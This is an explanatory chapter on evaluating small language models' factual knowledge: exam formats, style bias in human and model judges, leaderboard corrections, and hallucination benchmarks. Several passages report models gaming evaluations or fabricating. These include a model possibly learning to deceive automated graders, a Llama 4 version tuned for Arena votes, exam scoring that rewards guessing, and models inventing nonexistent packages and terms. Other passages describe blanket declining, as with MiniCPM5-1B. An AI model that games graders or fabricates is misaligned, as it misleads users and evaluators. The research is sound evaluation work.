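Developers of newer small models often report knowledge scores only from multiple-choice tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives MMLU-Pro scores of 60.0% for the phone-sized E2B, 69.4% for E4B and 77.2% for the 12B model, all with thinking, but no SimpleQA scores. Gemma 3 27B scored 67.6%, almost 10 points below the new 12B model, which is less than half its size. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that two somewhat larger models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, matched versions of GPT-5 on its overall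 index but trailed them by a wide margin on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge.

### What the Phi models gave up

The Phi models show how a developer can raise exam scores without adding facts. Microsoft trained Phi-4 largely on synthetic text, which other models had written to teach reasoning step by step. Abdin and colleagues also trained an experimental 13B model on synthetic text alone. It scored higher than Phi-3 by 0.8 points on MMLU, 4.0 on MMLU-Pro and 4.9 on MATH. But it scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without answer options. Including more rewritten web pages in the synthetic text reduced that gap to 7.7 points.

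In a comparison of training mixtures, one with more ordinary web text than Phi-4's produced a model that scored 6.9 points higher on TriviaQA and 0.6 points lower on MMLU. Judged by MMLU alone, the web text would have seemed slightly harmful. Abdin and colleagues restored some web text to protect factual knowledge, but they accept that Phi-4's size still limits how many facts it knows.

Phi-4 scored 3.0% on SimpleQA, compared with 7.6% for Phi-3, but this gap probably overstates how much less Phi-4 knows. Before it was trained as a chat assistant, Phi-4 was only 0.7 to 1.5 points behind Phi-3 on TriviaQA. The later training included examples meant to reduce hallucinations, so some of the SimpleQA gap may come from Phi-4 declining to answer.

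Later work on Phi emphasised reasoning even more. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), the additional training covered only science, technology, maths, code and safety, with a final stage on maths alone. By November 2026, Microsoft had replaced Phi-4-mini in its Edge browser with the 2.3B Aion Instruct (Faisal, *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*, 2026). Microsoft promotes the new model for tasks such as summarising, where the input already contains the facts.

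### Reasoning, recognition and recall

Better reasoning explains much of the recent rise in small models' exam scores. Between Phi-3 and Phi-4, scores rose from 44.6% to 80.4% on MATH and by 19 points on MMLU-Pro, while factual recall did not improve. Gemma 4 E2B roughly equals Gemma 3 27B on GPQA Diamond and beats it by 37.5% to 20.8% on AIME 2026, a maths contest. Gemma 4 E2B has about a fifth as many parameters in total, and the number of facts stored per parameter has barely increased in recent years, so it is unlikely to have caught up by storing more facts. Practice with multiple-choice questions may also have helped Phi-4. One stage of its training used 132,859 multiple-choice examples, more than it used for maths and code combined.

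Recognition accounts for another part of the gap. Measuring it requires asking the same question with and without the options. Chandak and colleagues did this for two exams, keeping only questions that two human graders thought had a single answer even without options. On GPQA Diamond, removing the options lowered scores by more than 20% across the models. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B on hard MATH problems, where it solved about 52% without options and significantly more with them. When its results differed between formats, the model had usually picked the right option for a problem it couldn't solve without them.

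A loss of that kind would take Phi-4's MMLU score from 84.8% to somewhere in the 60s, still far above its 3% on SimpleQA. Most of the gap must therefore come from the questions themselves. Many MMLU questions require reasoning or textbook facts that appear in many places, whereas SimpleQA tests rarely mentioned facts. No published experiment has measured exactly how much of the gap comes from the format and how much from the questions, because that would require testing the same facts in both formats and separating out the ones a model can work out.

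Open questions can also understate what a small model knows, because the model may give a right answer in a form the grader rejects. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) tests a method that restricts a model's replies to recognised names. On one set of questions, this raised Llama 3.1 8B from 20.8 to 33.0 on a measure that combines precision and recall, and the 1.7B SmolLM2 from 8.0 to 14.6. But these questions had fairly few possible answers, so the restriction also made guessing easier, as a long list of options would.

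The choice of measure can change a SimpleQA Verified score too. Epoch AI reports the share of all questions answered correctly. Google uses the harmonic mean of that share and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A model that attempts 20 of 100 questions and gets 10 of them right scores 10% by Epoch AI's measure and 2 × 10 × 50 / (10 + 50) = 16.7% by Google's.

### Answering once and answering every time

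Most exams include each question only once, so a lucky answer counts as much as a dependable one. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the difference by testing 18 models from leading developers, including their cheaper, faster ones, on 544 questions in families of four close variants. People find the questions easy. One example is how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

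The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The largest drop was in a model that solved about 99% of the families at least once in four tries but only 19% of them consistently.

The method of choosing questions widened this gap. Each original question had to be one that at least one of five leading models got wrong at least once in four tries, which favours questions that models answer inconsistently. The exam also isn't mainly about facts, since visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and it wasn't run on small open-weight models. But the same kind of gap can appear on any test if a model's answers vary between tries. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, independently on every try, it will on average get 99.8% of questions right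 at least once in four tries, but only 41% right all four times. If it always gets the same 80% of questions right, both figures are 80%. A single-try score can't distinguish these two models, although only the second will reliably get the same questions right again.

Small models can waver on facts too, as Gemma 3 4B and 12B did when Calderon and colleagues prompted them to think.

### The case for multiple choice

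Multiple-choice tests are quick to run, and software can grade them exactly. But in tests of 17 models, Chandak and colleagues found that open questions cost no more, even including the cost of a second model to compare each reply with the right answer. Models write more when given options, because they often try to solve the problem first and then go through the options one by one.

Many exam questions also make no sense without their options. When Chandak and colleagues kept only the questions that people could answer without seeing the options, they lost more than half. The formats that replace lettered options also have weaknesses. The IronLLM developers found most exams too hard for a 0.6B model, so they added a fill-in-the-blank format to follow its progress in training. Chandak and colleagues tried a related method on MATH, choosing the option that the model gave the highest probability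 as a continuation of the question. The results were almost unrelated to whether the model could solve the problem.

The better defence of multiple-choice tests is that recognition is a form of knowledge. A model that reliably picks the Boardwalk from four Manchester clubs has learned something about Oasis, even if it can't produce the name unaided. The reversal curse doesn't affect recognition, so multiple-choice questions can also reveal links that open questions miss. Recognition helps someone choose from a short list, but answering an open question takes recall, and a multiple-choice score is a poor guide to that.

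Chandak and colleagues recommend reporting multiple-choice scores alongside scores on open-ended questions, because a model might learn to write replies that deceive an automated grader. A multiple-choice answer avoids this problem because it is a single letter, which can be checked exactly and has no wording that could persuade the grader.

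## How fluent style misleads human and automated judges

Software can check a multiple-choice answer against a key, but most replies people want from a chatbot run to several paragraphs and have no key. Developers therefore ask people, or other language models, which of two replies is better. A judge notices the wording at once, but checking the facts takes time and often requires knowledge the judge doesn't have.

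### Small models that learned to write like ChatGPT

In 2023, many developers trained small open-weight models on answers written by ChatGPT, and some reported that their models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers, for example, estimated that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models of 1.5B, 7B and 13B parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

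About 70 crowd workers, paid online for small tasks, then compared the imitation models' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts. They did not know which model had written which reply, and they could call the two equal. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4 also served as a judge, and its ratings followed the same trends.

After this broad training, however, the models did no better than before on any fixed-answer test of knowledge or coding, and sometimes did worse. The table gives accuracy in percent on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about subjects in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31%.

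| Size | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After training on short factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The models had learned ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA model also gave a list 13% of the time, and the imitation model did so 81% of the time. A second reply from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. The share of replies that GPT-4 rated as authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%.

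In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both answer a question about how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, a simpler way of training a program by trial and error. Both answers open with an overview, list the differences and close with a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly right. It explains that a second component, the critic, estimates the value of each situation, which makes learning more stable. The imitation model's answer claims that standard REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, but REINFORCE has no critic. Gudibande and colleagues call this answer completely inaccurate, yet a reader who doesn't know the subject has no obvious reason to prefer ChatGPT's.

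The 70% figure includes ties, so a worker who rated every pair equal would have given the imitation models a score of 100%. The result therefore shows that workers often failed to see ChatGPT's advantage, but it does not show that they preferred the imitations.

The lower scores on Natural Questions may not mean that the models lost facts either. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a mismatch between conversational training and the test, which accepts only short answers that match exactly. In a narrower experiment that supports this, they had ChatGPT generate 6,000 factual questions with answers of a few words, and trained models on those alone. The 13B model's score rose to 27%, only 4 points below ChatGPT's. Six thousand examples could hardly supply most of the facts in the test, so they probably taught the model mainly to put facts it had already learned into the expected form.

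### Planting errors in good answers

Real replies differ in many ways at once, so the imitation study can't show how much a false statement lowers an answer's rating. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, measured this by adding flaws deliberately. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and corrected the versions by hand where necessary. Some versions contained factual errors, some contained the spelling or grammar mistakes of a person learning English, and each kind was written at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The major errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute playing and yoga.

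The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries (the "experts"), GPT-4 and Claude-1. Wu and Aji turned their choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the expected score of A against B, counting a tie as half a win, is

E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. The table shows how many points each flaw cost, compared with the correct 100-word answer.

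| Flaw | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 17 | 25 | 67 | 55 |
| About three minor factual errors | 59 | 138 | 276 | 138 |
| About three major factual errors | 66 | 270 | 621 | 341 |
| Half the length | 121 | 133 | 386 | 268 |
| Spelling mistakes | 50 | 24 | 269 | 194 |
| Grammar mistakes | 76 | 54 | 711 | 416 |

Crowd workers penalised a correct but short answer almost twice as much as a full-length answer with three major errors. By the formula, the full-length correct answer has an expected score of 67% against the short one and 59% against the one with major errors. The experts gave more weight to the facts than the crowd workers did. GPT-4 and Claude-1 also penalised major errors heavily, but they penalised bad grammar even more.

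Some of the penalty for short answers is reasonable, because the instructions to the model judges listed level of detail as one factor to consider. The expert figures are rough, since the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, or about 33 for each version. GPT-4 sometimes preferred a long answer to an entirely correct short one even after pointing out false statements in the long one.

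### How often model judges find a false fact

The errors that small models make, such as a wrong year or surname, are usually less obvious than Floga. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) tested whether automated judges notice such errors by altering 54 good Korean answers. Three reviewers had to agree that each altered passage was false. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet assessed the answers one at a time, and each found the error in only 9 of the 54.

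GPT-4o and Claude caught larger alterations far more often. In the 34 answers where only individual words were altered, GPT-4o caught one error and Claude none. In the seven answers where a whole paragraph was altered, GPT-4o caught four and Claude six. A judge may notice an altered paragraph without knowing the facts, because the change can disturb the argument, whereas a swapped name leaves the argument intact.

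Both judges did better when they saw the altered answer beside the original, choosing the true version 67% and 69% of the time. But some of these choices were right for the wrong reasons. GPT-4o identified the actual error in only 26 cases and Claude in 32, and they invented false reasons in 13 and 16 cases. In practice, judges rarely have an almost identical true answer for comparison.

Son and colleagues also tested two reward models, which score answers and often stand in for human preferences in chatbot training. The models chose the true version 39% and 43% of the time. With 54 pairs, these figures are not clearly below the 50% expected from chance, but they give no evidence that the models can detect the errors. A chatbot trained on such scores gets little reward for choosing the right name over a plausible wrong one.

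The results may reflect the judges' weaker knowledge of Korean culture, but model judges have also had trouble with scientific text. *ReFACT* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was right only 60% of the time when comparing true scientific answers with altered ones. The model located the false words in 66% of cases where the alteration was a negation, but in only 47% where one name or term replaced another.

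### Formatting, length and confidence

Later experiments keep the facts the same and vary only the presentation. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five model judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges chose the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. Two human readers chose it 57% of the time on average. The human sample is tiny, but it suggests that most of the model judges' preference did not come from markdown being easier to read.

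Length had a less consistent effect. Soumik expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without making them better, then scored each judge by the share of its verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. When the shorter answer was an incomplete copy of the longer one, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, so they could recognise when extra length was useful.

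Judges' biases can differ between models, and they change over time. In Wu and Aji's study, GPT-4 and Claude-1 favoured whichever answer came first, but none of Soumik's five judges showed more than a slight preference for either position.

Confident wording could help small models in particular. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) distinguishes a bias towards assertive answers over hedged ones from a bias towards concrete details such as numbers and technical terms. Both biases would favor a small model that firmly states an invented year over one that admits it doesn't know the year, even though the second model's answer contains no false statement.

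### Leaderboards that correct for style

The largest collections of human judgments come from public websites where people vote on models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it, but their writing style still can. The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI engineer, grew suspicious when some models, often small ones, ranked near the top despite having "little to no real-world knowledge".

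In August 2024, the organisation behind the site introduced a correction, which it explains in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). Each model has a strength β, and the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f × Δ_f)

Δ_f is the difference between the two replies in a style feature f, such as length or the number of headings, and γ_f is how much that feature helps a reply to win. Fitting β and γ together separates the general advantage of long or heavily formatted replies from the models' strengths, β. The correction divides the difference in length by the two replies' combined length. Before rescaling, 520 tokens against 500 therefore counts as 0.02, and 40 against 20 as 0.33. Length had the largest effect, eight times that of lists, the next largest.

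After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The "mini" models were the cheaper versions in their families, but their developers have not disclosed their sizes. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the corrected ranking has been Arena's default since May 2025. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a second leaderboard, which corrects for length, formatting and loading time.

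Tone also matters. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reported that very positive replies beat neutral ones in 64% of their matchups. Adding tone and emoji to the correction lowered the rank of an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Developers can also aim for votes directly. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta had customised this version "to optimize for human preference" and should have made that clearer.

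The best recent figures for a model of known small size come from Compar:IA, a French government website. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 votes on 116 models. When a reply had one standard deviation more bold text than its rival, its odds of winning were 19% higher, after allowing for other formatting and for which models wrote the replies. That would raise a 50% chance of winning to 54%. Allowing for length and language as well reduced the increase in odds to 11%.

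Correcting for formatting moved the 8B model Qwen3 from 80th place to 102nd. Large models that use a lot of formatting fell almost as far: Mistral Large went from 3rd to 24th and the 120B GPT-OSS from 37th to 56th. The correction therefore depends on a model's writing habits, not directly on its size.

A lower rank after correcting for formatting doesn't prove that style had fooled the voters, because bold text and headings can make an answer easier to use, and better models may also organise their answers better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on tests instead of votes. For the 38 models in both, the correlation was 0.72 before correcting for formatting and 0.70 after, a difference well within the margin of error. Votes do carry information about ability, but correcting for formatting did not measurably improve how well they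 matched the test results.

Style correction also can't detect a false fact. Suppose two replies about Oasis have the same length, tone and formatting, but one names the Boardwalk and the other names a club in London. There is no style difference to correct, so the result depends on whether the voter knows or checks the answer.

### What better judging costs

The most direct remedy is to have people who know the subject grade the answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), legal experts assessed models' answers to a Polish qualifying exam for members of a public appeals body. They found "cardinal errors" of legal logic and worried that the models' "deceptive fluency" could mislead inexperienced lawyers. Another model's grades differed substantially from the experts' grades.

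Human judges are slow and expensive. Wu and Aji's experts needed about 20 minutes for ten comparisons, so judging all 5,280 would have taken 176 hours. Son and colleagues paid annotators $10 an hour, and ratings took 150 seconds on average, so each cost about 42 cents. Soumik's most accurate automated method cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison and agreed with human preferences 71% of the time. It had Gemini 2.5 Flash reason through a list of criteria twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. But matching human preferences is of limited value when the people may not have checked the facts.

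Arena can't choose its voters, but in November 2025 it introduced a ranking that uses only the 5.5% of prompts that require the most expertise, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. People who write such prompts may be better able to judge the replies, though they don't necessarily know the answers.

An easier change is to ask about accuracy separately. When Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 for one overall verdict, it rated long answers with about three minor errors above short correct ones, by 1206 points to 1096. When they asked only about accuracy, the short correct answers led by 1158 to 993. They also asked separately about helpfulness and language, so each comparison took three queries instead of one. Asking about accuracy separately did not help the crowd workers, who rated short answers with major errors almost as accurate as short correct ones.

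Reference answers help more, because the judge can compare a reply with the right answer instead of relying on its own knowledge. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model judge used this method on short factual answers and agreed with a human grader 98% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of question. The main drawback is that someone must first find the right answers and list acceptable variants. The method also suits only questions with a definite answer, and a reference that only names the Boardwalk can't help the judge catch a false date elsewhere in the reply.

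A judge can score a longer reply by splitting it into statements that are each true or false, checking them separately and reporting the share that are true. In the actor-critic example, the four differences that the imitation model listed would become four claims, and their polished arrangement would no longer raise the score. In a check of 500 facts, *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) found that a model judge was 92% accurate on facts from short answers and 94% on facts from long ones.

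If a judge is right about each claim 94% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will assess every claim in a ten-claim reply correctly only 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54). Checking each claim also takes ten decisions, while an overall verdict takes one. A model can also raise its share of true claims by making fewer claims, so reports need to include the number of claims with the score.

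A judge that checks claims from memory will still miss facts it doesn't know, but search can help. SourceVerify already uses search to check scholarly references. General claims are harder to check because the judge has to find a suitable page and decide whether it supports the exact wording. Each claim needs at least one search, which adds cost and delay, and the rarest facts may have no reliable page.

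### Misled judges and missing knowledge

A judge's preference for a false answer shows that presentation can outweigh accuracy, but it doesn't show what the model that wrote the answer knows. In Wu and Aji's experiment, for example, GPT-4 wrote both the correct answers and the ones with planted errors, so the errors aren't evidence of gaps in its knowledge.

The imitation study's evidence about knowledge comes from Natural Questions, not from the crowd workers. Even that evidence depends on how the models learned to answer. The same 7B model scored 17%, 10% or 22% depending on its final training, which probably changed the answers it could give much more than the knowledge it had stored. Judges can also underrate a model's knowledge, since a correct answer in one plain sentence may lose to a longer, wrong one.

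## Small models in use: declining to answer and looking things up

Someone who asks a small model a question usually has no answer key or separate grader to check the answer. A model that holds few facts can still be trustworthy if it declines to answer when it lacks the relevant fact, or if it answers from a document that contains the answer. Developers now train small models to do both, with mixed success.

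### A score that penalises wrong answers

The scores of −2 for the 15B MiniCPM5 and −6 for Qwen3.8 come from a test built to reward declining, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program drafted the questions from official and academic sources, and the team used leading models' replies to keep the set hard. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton. The right answer is 24.8. A reply of 25 counts as partly right, 28.0 as wrong, and "I'm not certain" as declining. Models can't look anything up, and the prompt tells them that declining is better than answering wrongly.

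If a model gets c questions right, p partly right and i wrong, and declines a, its three scores are

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right, including those it declined. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, not the share of its answers that are false.

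Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 80. Its index is 0, its accuracy is 10% and its hallucination rate is 10/90, or 11%. A second model answers all 100 and gets 30 right and 70 wrong, which is three times as many right answers and seven times as many wrong ones. Its accuracy is 30%, but its index is −40 and its hallucination rate is 100%.

Someone reading a single reply needs a fourth figure, the share of the model's answers that are right. If partly right answers are left out, this share is c / (c + i), which is 50% for the first model and 30% for the second. None of the three published scores gives it directly, but any two are enough to estimate it.

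A model that declined every question would score 0 on the index. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and calculate that such a model would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested. Such a model seemed unlikely at the time, because even the most cautious one tested attempted 42% of the questions.

### The 1B model with the lowest hallucination rate

In May 2026, MiniCPM5-1B scored −1 by declining the vast majority of questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026). Its rivals under 2B parameters mostly guessed, and scored between −70 and −89. In September 2026, the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* gave MiniCPM5-1B a hallucination rate of 1%, the lowest of any model, large or small. The next lowest was 12%, for G9v3-3B.

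These two figures limit how accurate the model could have been. A hallucination rate that rounds to 1% means fewer than 1.5 wrong answers per 100 questions asked. An index that rounds to −1 means that, on the few questions the model did answer, wrong answers outnumbered right ones by at least 0.5 per 100 questions asked. So if the model's results did not change between May and September, it answered at most 1% of the questions correctly, or about 60 of the 6,000.

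One user asked on the model's download page whether such a low rate made the model an almost ideal engine for looking up knowledge. OpenBMB replied that a small model can reach such a rate by often refusing to answer, and that the result does not show an advanced ability to retrieve knowledge.

OpenBMB has not explained how the model learned to decline. The model's documentation, *MiniCPM5 1B*, lists several stages of training. The model first learned from ordinary text, and then from 400 billion tokens of example replies. OpenBMB next used reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies, to train teacher models that specialised in fields such as maths, code, writing and answering questions from memory. The memory questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Finally, the small model wrote its own replies to the teachers' prompts, and training moved its probabilities for each next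 token towards the teachers' probabilities.

The memory questions are the most likely source of the refusals, because OpenBMB lists them among the data meant to improve reliability. Whether they are depends largely on the reward a teacher model received for "I don't know", which the documentation does not give. If a wrong answer earned a lower reward than a refusal, the teacher would have learned to refuse whenever its confidence was low, and the 1B model would have learned to do the same from the teacher.

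The next model in the series answers more often. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the 2.6B-parameter MiniCPM5-2B attempted 29% of the questions and answered 8% of all questions correctly. The table compares its results per 100 questions with those of other models, calculated from published rates.

| Model | Size | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Share of answers that are right |
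|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | 1.1B | 1 or fewer | About 1 | About 98 | Under 50% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 2.6B | 8 | 20 | 72 | 29% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9B | 16 | 69 | 15 | 19% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Undisclosed | 16 | 22 | 62 | 42% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Undisclosed | 36 | 31 | 33 | 54% |

Qwen3.5 9B and Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the same number of right answers, but Qwen gave three times as many wrong ones. MiniCPM5-2B gave half as many right answers as Qwen, but its answers were more likely to be right than Qwen's, although about 70% of them were wrong. The questions are for specialists, and any of the models would do better on everyday facts.

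In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a new version of the test that drops questions that had become too easy. The lowest hallucination rates are now 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. MiniCPM5-1B is not among them. It may have done worse on the new questions, or Artificial Analysis may not have run it on them. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index, at 54. Together with its hallucination rate, this implies about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions, so more than 90% of its answers are right. No small model comes close to answering this many questions correctly while declining most of the rest.

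Artificial Analysis has also changed how the test counts towards its overall ranking. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy now contributes up to 10 points out of 100, and avoiding hallucination up to 5. Separating the two makes it easier to see which one a model is good at, but a model can still score higher by declining to answer. One that declined every question would get 5 points, while one that answered every question and got 40% right would get 4.

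### Why most exams reward guessing

Most tests of knowledge give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while declining scores 0, so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this kind of grading helps to keep models hallucinating, and Jackson and colleagues cite that argument in support of their own scoring.

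Suppose a test asks for the founding years of 1,000 towns, and a model can narrow each one down to 50 equally likely years. If it guesses every time, it will get about 20 right and make about 980 false statements. Its score of 2% is still higher than the zero it would get by declining every time, so a developer who uses such scores to choose between two versions of a model will release the one that guesses. Training that rewards answers in the same way makes a model guess more.

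A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs k points, a guess earns on average

p − k × (1 − p)

A guess has a positive expected score only if p, the probability that it is right, is greater than k / (1 + k), where k is the penalty for a wrong answer. AA-Omniscience sets k at 1, so guessing helps only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. A penalty of 3 points raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 points raises it to 90%. A tester can choose a penalty to suit the use, since a wrong answer matters less in a pub quiz than in a question about a dose of medicine.

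When wrong answers are penalized, a model can score higher by declining questions it would probably get wrong. To identify those questions, it needs a reasonable estimate of its own chance of being right, which researchers call calibration. A model that estimated its chances accurately and answered only when they were above 50% would be right on more than half of the questions it attempted. MiniCPM5-2B was right on about 29%, so it either misjudged its chances or had not learned to act on them. The same reasoning applies to every model with a negative index, because each would have scored higher by declining every question. When Jackson and colleagues published the test, only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

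Exam grading explains why models keep guessing better than it explains why they start. In the biography experiments, Zucchet and colleagues saw overconfident predictions about unknown people in models trained only to predict text. Next-word training doesn't teach a model to write "I don't know" after "Oasis played their first gig at the", because articles about bands don't continue that way. Developers have to train the model to decline afterward, and any test that gives no credit for declining works against that effort.

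### Requests for software that doesn't exist

A model that gives a wrong date may have misremembered a real one, but any confident answer about something invented is a fabrication, because there is nothing to remember. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on 270 programming requests that no one could fulfil and 91 similar requests that were possible. Some of the 270 asked for a task that mathematicians have proved impossible. Others named an item that sounded real but did not exist, such as dotenv-vault-lite, supposedly a package on npm, the public catalogue of JavaScript software. Another model judged the replies and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample.

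The table shows how often, in percent, the models invented an answer.

| Model size | Impossible tasks | Plausible items that don't exist | JavaScript and Rust packages that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B | 84 | 88 | 100 |
| 14B to 32B | 49 | 71 | 90 |
| 80B or more | 32 | 61 | 85 |

The last column is a subset of the one before it. Size helped much more with impossible tasks than with missing items. One likely reason is that many textbooks explain why a famous problem has no solution, but hardly anyone writes that a package called dotenv-vault-lite does not exist. To detect that it is missing, a model would need to have learned the real packages well enough to rule it out, and most packages are rarely mentioned. When the request misspelled the name of a real package, which the models had often seen spelled correctly, they accepted the misspelled name only 14% of the time.

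An attacker can register a name that models tend to invent, and a developer who follows the model's instructions will then install the attacker's code. The models gave two-thirds of their invented names without any caveat, and the two oldest 7B models, CodeLlama and CodeGemma, added one to only 4% of theirs.

The table probably overstates the effect of size, because the four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024 and the five largest from 2025 and 2026. Comparisons within a model family are fairer. Across all requests, the rate fell from 69% for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to 37% for the 32B version, but it was 46% for both the 20B and the 120B versions of GPT-OSS. The rate for Gemma 4 31B was 29%, far below the 53% for the 671B DeepSeek-V3.2.

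The models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 replies to the possible requests, so developers could make them decline more often without losing much. The rate also varied with wording, from 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language to 64% when the user asked for an example for internal documentation. The second wording makes the task sound routine, which makes the models less likely to decline it.

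### Invented terms and events

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, ran a broader test covering medicine, law, science and public events. They recombined parts of real names and terms to create more than 60,000 invented ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text. Then they asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, when it began and where it was. They counted every reply as a hallucination unless the model declined to answer.

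The table gives hallucination rates in percent for three of the questions. The first two columns cover terms, and the third covers named things such as festivals and battles.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | Where did it take place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17 | 23 | 33 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 9 | 19 |
| Qwen3 14B | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 14 | 43 |
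| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 26 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 51 | 36 |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 55 | 35 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 85 |

Larger models did not always do better. In the Qwen3 family, the rates fell as size increased to 14B, then rose at 32B, and Llama 3 70B did worse than the 8B version on two of the three questions. A larger model may have more related facts to build a convincing story from, though differences in the final stages of training could produce the same pattern. Gemma 3 12B invented far more than other models of about its size.

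Models made up answers more often when asked about a thing as if it existed. When asked directly whether a made-up thing existed, GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, wrongly said yes only 5% of the time. When asked where it took place, the model made up an answer 80% of the time with little reasoning and 68% with more. A user who is unsure of a name can therefore do better by first asking whether the thing exists, although this would still often fail with Gemma 3 12B.

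Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B did best on the full test, hallucinating 7% and 9% of the time. They also declined more often than other models when Jung and Gonen asked about common, real things, so part of their good result comes from a general reluctance to answer. Of 64 sampled replies that declined, 23 still went on to make specific claims about related subjects, and 11 of those 23 contained something false.

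A few of the invented terms have a plausible meaning that can be worked out from their parts. In "levamisole dermatitis", for example, levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor could reasonably explain what the phrase would mean. Jung and Gonen allowed for this in part by counting a cautious guess from a term's parts as declining to answer. A model that explained the phrase without any caution would still count as hallucinating.

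How models handle invented concepts also helps predict how they handle rare, real ones. Across models and questions, the rate of declining on invented concepts correlated strongly with the rate on rare concepts (0.76) and only weakly with the rate on common ones (0.32). The high hallucination rates of specialist models on invented terms are therefore worrying. On invented medical terms, Google's MedGemma 4B hallucinated 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general Gemma 3 4B. But BioMistral 7B, also trained on medical text, hallucinated more often than the general Mistral model it came from (76% against 67%). A legal version of Mistral hallucinated 90% of the time on invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model.

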